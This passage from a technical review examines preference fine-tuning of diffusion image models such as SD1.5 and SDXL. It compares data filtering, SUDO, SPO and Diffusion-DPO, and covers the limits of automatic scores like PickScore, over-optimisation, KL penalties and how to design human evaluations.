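On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, training on the full dataset raised SD1.5's PickScore from 20.82 to 21.19, and training on the 5,000 selected pairs raised it to 21.64. SDXL's score rose from 22.23 to 22.73 with the full dataset and to 22.76 with the selected pairs. Training SDXL on the selected pairs took 18 GPU hours, compared with 1,760 for the full dataset, and used each pair fewer than three times. Three people judged the images for each of 400 prompts. Overall, they preferred the model trained on the selected pairs 54.8 percent of the time and the model trained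 on the full dataset 37.0 percent of the time.

Yang, Kim and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing pairs for SD1.5. Choosing the pairs with the smallest PickScore differences gave the worst result among the components they tested. Random selection did worse than FiFA, and so did choosing the pairs whose preferred images scored highest. The difference within each pair therefore mattered more than the quality of the preferred image, which would be surprising if Diffusion-DPO depended on imitating excellent images. By contrast, *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) selects by the quality of the preferred image, keeping the top 512 pairs from a set built on professional photographs.

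Clear differences also make labels more reliable, which helps explain why a few thousand pairs can be enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the higher-scoring image 95 percent of the time when the scores differ by about 3, but only 55 percent of the time when they differ by 0.2. According to Im and Li's formula for noisy labels, learning from the close pairs would take about 81 times as many examples as learning from the clear ones.

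But the selected pairs contain more information than 5,000 human choices. PickScore, which was used to select them, was trained on Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, so the filtered model benefits indirectly from far more labels than it is trained on. The choice of scoring model also affects which scores improve. When Yang, Kim and colleagues filtered HPDv2 with HPSv2 and trained SDXL on the result, its HPSv2 score rose from 26.85 to 27.26, more than with the full dataset. Its PickScore fell slightly, from 22.28 to 22.24, whereas training on the full dataset raised it to 22.32.

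Using more data can also make a model produce more harmful images, a problem separate from image quality. Yang, Kim and colleagues generated 200 images of women and girls from three neutral prompts and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic increased the share of harmful images by at least 30 percent for every prompt, while the model trained on filtered data produced fewer harmful images than the base model.

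### What the dispreferred images add

The most direct evidence that dispreferred images are useful comes from contrastive PGD, which fine-tunes two models and subtracts the prediction of the one trained on those images. Its average win rate on SDXL was 70.8 percent, although SFT on preferred images alone made SDXL worse in Peng and colleagues' tests. The difference between the two models can help even if neither is better than the base model.

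If the labels were random, both models would train on the same mix of images, and the difference between them would average out to zero. The method's gains must therefore come from the labels, or from something that varies with them, such as which generator made the image. Jiang and colleagues found that contrastive PGD beat PGD on SD1.5 but only matched it on SDXL. They suggest that contrastive PGD works better than PGD when the training images are unlike the base model's.

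Peng and colleagues tested whether the dispreferred image in each pair has to be one that people rejected. Their method, SUDO, keeps each preferred image and its prompt but replaces the rejected image with a random one from the training set. It averages the SFT loss and the Diffusion-DPO loss on these artificial pairs. SUDO's average win rate was 80.8 percent on SD1.5 and 69.4 percent on SDXL, higher than Diffusion-DPO's on both.

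This shows that a comparison loss can produce large gains without any human judgement of the two images in a pair. The reason lies in what the loss learns. If preferred images for prompt c come from a distribution p₊ and dispreferred ones from p₋, the best implicit reward is

log[ p₊(x|c) / p₋(x|c) ]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. SUDO draws p₋ from images made for any prompt, so its reward is approximately log[ p(x|c) / p(x) ], which is high for images that suit this prompt more than others. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same ratio. SUDO may therefore work largely by building stronger guidance into the model.

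The scores fit this explanation. On SD1.5, SUDO raised CLIP from 32.58 to 34.79, compared with only 33.19 for Diffusion-DPO. SUDO trains only on images that people preferred, so its random images should be about as good as the ones it rewards. General image quality then largely cancels in the comparison, which may be why the method still helps SDXL. Removing the SFT loss on SD1.5 barely changed the results, so imitation was not the main cause of the gain there either.

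Human comparisons kept one advantage, on PickScore. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO won 72.6 percent of PickScore comparisons, against 60.8 percent for SUDO, although SUDO was well ahead on HPSv2 and ImageReward. The rejected images seem to add information about Pick-a-Pic users' choices that random images do not, or at least information that raises PickScore.

A visible difference in quality within each pair did not guarantee an improvement over SFT alone. When Peng and colleagues made the dispreferred image by blurring the preferred one, SD1.5's ImageReward (multiplied by 100) was 4, compared with 45 for SFT alone and 71 for SUDO. Swapping blocks of the preferred image instead gave 24. Learning to avoid blur or scrambled layouts helps little if the model rarely produces them, and pushing the model away from images so similar to the preferred ones can undo some of the gain from SFT.

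On SD1.5, the safeguard that Fu and colleagues added to Diffusion-DPO raised scores while bringing the update much closer to SFT, which suggests that the gain comes more from better images than from the comparisons. They report improvements on SDXL too. The dispreferred images may still carry useful information, even when training uses only a small part of their gradient.

A model trained on its own images cannot improve by copying a better generator. SPO, introduced in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), uses 4,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts without their images. The model generates candidates during training, and a scoring model trained on Pick-a-Pic comparisons picks the better and worse ones. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the SDXL version won an average of 76.9 percent of comparisons with the base model, so human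 comparisons contain information that can improve SDXL without new images to imitate. But it won only 33 percent on CLIP for Pick-a-Pic prompts, a sign of over-optimisation. SPO also relies on a separate scoring model, so this result does not show that Diffusion-DPO extracts the same information.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Shuffling the preference labels would measure how much the choices contribute. For SFT, this means training on a randomly chosen image from each pair. If SD1.5 improved almost as much as it does with the preferred images, its gain would come mainly from the source of the images. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies used both preferred and dispreferred images for SFT, so this control needs little extra setup. For Diffusion-DPO, the updates from random labels cancel on average at the start of training, so the model should barely improve.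 Any substantial gain would have to come from a side effect of the loss.

A test could hold source quality equal by using only pairs in which one generator made both images with the same guidance scale. The model then could not succeed by learning to tell generators apart. HPDv3 records the source of many of its images, and Jiang and colleagues used these records to build their subset. Researchers could use them to select pairs from the same generator, then compare SFT, Diffusion-DPO and contrastive PGD on the same number of pairs, once with the real labels and once with shuffled ones.

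Drawing the pairs from the base model itself would also limit the win rate that imitation alone could reach. Suppose the model generates two images for a prompt and a perfectly consistent judge picks the better one. A third image from the same model is the best of the three one time in three, so the chosen image beats it two times in three. A model that imitated the chosen images perfectly would therefore have a win rate of 67 percent against the base model, or less if the labels were noisy. A higher win rate would mean that training had done more than copy the chosen images. The test would have to run without classifier-free guidance, which can amplify a small change and raise even an imitating model's win rate above 67 percent.

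Each method should also have its own tuned learning rate, and the comparison should include models at similar distances from the base model as well as models trained for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a conservative loss such as Diffusion-DPO could score below SFT on SD1.5 and above it on SDXL simply because it had changed the model less.

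## What the automatic scores and human judges can show

Most reported gains from preference training are measured by an automatic score, usually PickScore. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which is also the training data for most of these models, so any preference peculiar to Pick-a-Pic's users can influence both the models and the score used to evaluate them. If those users favoured saturated images, for example, a model trained on their choices could produce more saturated images and get a higher PickScore, even on new prompts.

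Scores trained on other people's choices give a rough idea of how much the shared data matters. Jiang and colleagues found that on Pick-a-Pic prompts, the Diffusion-DPO version of SD1.5 beat the base model 76.4 percent of the time on PickScore, but only 67.7 percent on HPSv2, 66.3 percent on HPSv3 and 60.6 percent on ImageReward. The SDXL version beat its base model 71.7 percent of the time on PickScore and between 65.8 and 77.6 percent on the other three. The shared data therefore does not fully explain the gain, although PickScore may exaggerate the gain on SD1.5. The comparison is rough because one score may respond more strongly than another to the same improvement.

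The other scores are not fully independent either. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, and the HPSv2 and ImageReward datasets take prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, a model trained on pairs labelled by HPSv2 beat most competitors on other public scores. The paper suggests that many scores share biases.

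This makes it hard to interpret a gain that carries over from one score to another. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) describes choosing an image's starting noise to raise one score, then checking the result on four scores. Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore carried over more often than gains on ImageReward. The paper concludes that HPSv2 and PickScore are better targets, but biases shared between the scores could produce the same pattern.

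### How often the scores match people's choices

The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label. The figures come from Wu and colleagues, who built HPDv2, and Ma and colleagues, who built HPDv3.

| Judge | ImageReward's test pairs | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | – |
| Aesthetic | 57.4 | 76.8 | – |
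| HPSv3 | – | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person predicting another | 65.3 | 78.1 | – |

Automatic scores tend to do best on the kind of data they were trained on. ImageReward is 2 points ahead of PickScore on ImageReward's test set, but 9 points behind on Pick-a-Pic's.

On HPDv2, the aesthetic score picks the image people preferred 76.8 percent of the time without using the prompt, which is better than ImageReward and nearly as good as another person. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), HPDv2's annotators prioritised image quality over the match to the prompt. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a score measures whether an image follows its prompt.

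PickScore's accuracy is 14 points lower on HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, than on HPDv2. When Ma and colleagues ranked whole models, PickScore worked well for weak models but less well for mid-range ones. It should therefore be more reliable for evaluating SD1.5 than for evaluating current systems.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. *RubricRM* (2026) reports mismatched images and incorrect preference labels in GenAI-Bench, another common test set, and uses a filtered version instead.

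### When the scores disagree

Methods that score similarly on one metric can score very differently on another. Jiang and colleagues measured win rates against SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Method | PickScore (%) | HPSv3 (%) | ImageReward (%) | Aesthetic (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| MaPO | 55.9 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 58.7 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 52.1 | 37.5 |
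| SPO | 89.4 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 33.3 |

SPO has by far the highest win rates on four of the scores and the lowest on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. This may be because SPO makes images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt. But *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that CLIP is only an indirect proxy for preference and can miss errors in fine-grained composition. SPO's win rate was also 78.8 percent on ImageReward, which *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) says emphasises the match to the prompt more than PickScore does. Having people judge only how well the images match their prompts could settle whether SPO makes them less faithful.

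Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this kind of conflict in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They generated 16 images with SDXL for each of 100,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each set, and trained SDXL on these pairs with DPO. They used three automatic scores, one at a time: MPS for overall preference, VQAscore for the match to the prompt and VILA for appearance alone. The table shows win rates against SDXL on PartiPrompts.

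| Score used to choose the pairs | MPS (%) | VQAscore (%) | VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| VQAscore | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VILA | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |

Training for appearance made images match their prompts less well. In one example, a model trained on VILA with Lee and colleagues' own method was given a prompt for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it, and it made the whole picture a drawing. Training for prompt match barely improved VQAscore and raised the appearance score more. DPO seems to change appearance much more easily than it improves prompt match, even when the labels favour images that match better.

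Models with similar PickScores can also differ in how well their images match the prompts. Lee and colleagues compared the released Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, trained on human choices, with a DPO model trained on SDXL images ranked by PickScore. Their average PickScores were almost the same, at 22.71 and 22.74. VQAscore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 0.834 for the model trained on human choices, 0.825 for the model trained on PickScore rankings, and 0.826 for SDXL. The human choices may have carried information about the prompt that PickScore does not capture, although the two models were also trained on different images.

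A model's average scores can all rise even if few individual images improve on every score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, therefore count the images that beat the base model's on several scores at once. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to raise its HPS score, its images beat the base model's in 88.3 percent of comparisons on HPS but 37.1 percent on CLIP. Only 8.0 percent improved on all four scores tested. If the four scores were unrelated, their separate win rates would imply 6.8 percent.

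A more accurate score does not necessarily prevent this. Ba and colleagues report that a score called HP predicts human choices with 88.5 percent accuracy, compared with 72.9 percent for HPS. A model trained on HP won 90.3 percent of comparisons scored by HP but only 44.3 percent of those scored by CLIP.

### Over-optimisation

A model that overfits does worse on new pairs labelled in the same way than on its training pairs. Over-optimisation can happen without this gap. The score keeps rising on new prompts while the images get worse, because the score rewards something people do not want. More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, but does not help with over-optimisation if the new data has the same bias.

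Suppose a model produces ordinary images, good images and images with a shortcut, such as extreme contrast, that inflates the automatic score. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but their automatic scores are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that training reaches the optimum of the usual objective, where each image's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β).

| Model | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Shortcut (%) | Average score | Average true value |
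|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 19 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| β = 1 | 58 | 37 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 29 | 51 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.25 | 2 | 25 | 73 | 1.71 | −0.47 |

The automatic score rises at every stage, but the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast, saturation and style among the features that a real image model can exploit in this way.

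A human study in *ImageReward* (2023) shows that a much larger gain in an automatic score can make little difference to how often people prefer the images. The researchers generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing by ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, while choosing by PickScore raised it to only 0.70. But people preferred the images chosen by ImageReward to the baseline 73.3 percent of the time, and those chosen by PickScore 72.2 percent of the time.

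Using the same scores to train the model helped less than using them to select among its images. People preferred the model's images 58.4 percent of the time after training with ImageReward and 56.9 percent after training with PickScore.

### What a KL penalty prevents

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the KL penalty, the standard defence against over-optimisation, mainly delays the problem. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning on explicit scores. With human-preference scores, the models settled into recurring styles, colours and templates. With GenEval, the models often left out the background. Training with the penalty was slower, but once it reached a similar score, the images had similar faults. Liang and colleagues based this finding on looking at images and give no measurements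 for it.

The example with three kinds of image suggests why. The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't indicate which part of the score is wrong, so a stronger penalty stops the model earlier on the same path.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and scored its images on HPSv3, which was not used in training. They measured diversity as the average difference between images made for the same prompt, using features from a separate vision model.

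| Training on GenEval | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Selective penalty with a diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the model lost more than a quarter of its diversity, and its HPSv3 score fell sharply. The ordinary penalty prevented both declines but left the GenEval score much lower. Liang and colleagues compared models at similar scores, whereas He and colleagues compared them after the same number of steps, so the two results are compatible.

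The penalty also slows real learning. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a model trained with a strong penalty and 28 percent for one trained without a penalty.

The selective penalty in the table applies only to the images whose GenEval score is unusually high compared with their scores on two other measures, about a tenth of the total. He and colleagues also update the reference model during training. With these changes, the model reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised training. Its HPSv3 score still fell below its starting value, but by much less, so over-optimisation at a given GenEval score is not inevitable.

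These experiments use online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new images throughout training and can learn to exploit the score. Diffusion-DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it has less opportunity to do this. Shekhar and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO hardly changed the diversity of SD1.5's images, so the diversity losses seen in reinforcement learning may not apply to it.

Closeness to the base model is separate from diversity. Jiang and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance and found that stronger preference guidance made images less natural, and very high weights made them chaotic. They show these results only as graphs, so it is hard to tell how much closeness is lost for a given gain in score.

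### What people prefer

Human evaluations avoid the shared biases of automatic scores, but they are usually small. In 2024, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 asked people to compare their two Diffusion-DPO models with the base versions on 128 PartiPrompts captions, with about three votes per caption for each comparison. People preferred the fine-tuned versions for both general quality and prompt following. The larger model's GenEval score also rose from 0.68 to 0.71, although its score for object placement fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

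The table gives results from two newer studies. Lee and colleagues' method, CaPO, trains on an image's average win rate against other images from the same model. Ba and colleagues' method, PG-OT, trains on several scores together.

| Comparison | Prompts | Raters | First model preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaPO against SDXL | 200 | 5 per pair | 54.5 |
| CaPO against Diffusion-DPO, both on SDXL | 200 | 5 per pair | 52.0 |
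| CaPO against SD3 Medium | 200 | 5 per pair | 53.5 |
| PG-OT against SD3.5 Turbo | 300 | 10 in total | 76.3 |
| PG-OT against SD3.5 Turbo trained on HPS | 300 | 10 in total | 74.2 |

If Lee and colleagues' percentages are shares of all 1,000 votes, treating the votes as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The real error is larger because votes on the same pair are not independent. CaPO's lead over SDXL is probably real, but its lead over Diffusion-DPO could easily be due to chance.

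The automatic scores gave CaPO a larger advantage over SDXL, with win rates of 61.2 percent on MPS and 79.2 percent on VILA. This does not prove that the scores were wrong, because automatic win rates are a poor measure of the size of an improvement. They count any increase in score, however small, as a win. If every new image were better by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, a perfectly accurate score would give a win rate of 100 percent, but people would choose the new image only 55 percent of the time.

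Ba and colleagues' results suggest that training on HPS alone did little to make people prefer a model's images. Human judges chose PG-OT over the HPS-trained model almost as often as they chose it over the original. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that people would prefer the HPS-trained model to the original only about 53 percent of the time, although it won 88.3 percent of comparisons scored by HPS.

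That estimate is rough. The win rates in this study are all multiples of 1/93, so each is probably based on about 93 judgements. If so, sampling error would allow anything from about 37 to 69 percent. The human and automatic comparisons also used different sets of prompts.

### What a sound test would need

To test whether a model has learned a general preference, researchers would need prompts from a different source and raters who did not label the training data. Raters should judge appearance and the match to the prompt separately, since training can improve one while making the other worse. Each model should produce several images per prompt so that researchers can detect a loss of diversity.

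The number of prompts matters more than the number of votes on each. With one vote per prompt, a study needs about 780 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 200 prompts, the true preference would have to be about 60 percent for the same chance of detection.

Automatic scores could extend such a test if their training data came from other people and other images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a candidate score trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 image generators from April 2025 to June 2026. During training, the researchers randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make it harder to raise the score by changing these features alone.

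The score does not explicitly measure whether an image follows its prompt, so a test would need a separate metric for that. The researchers also use the score to train image models, so it is no longer an independent measure of those models' quality.
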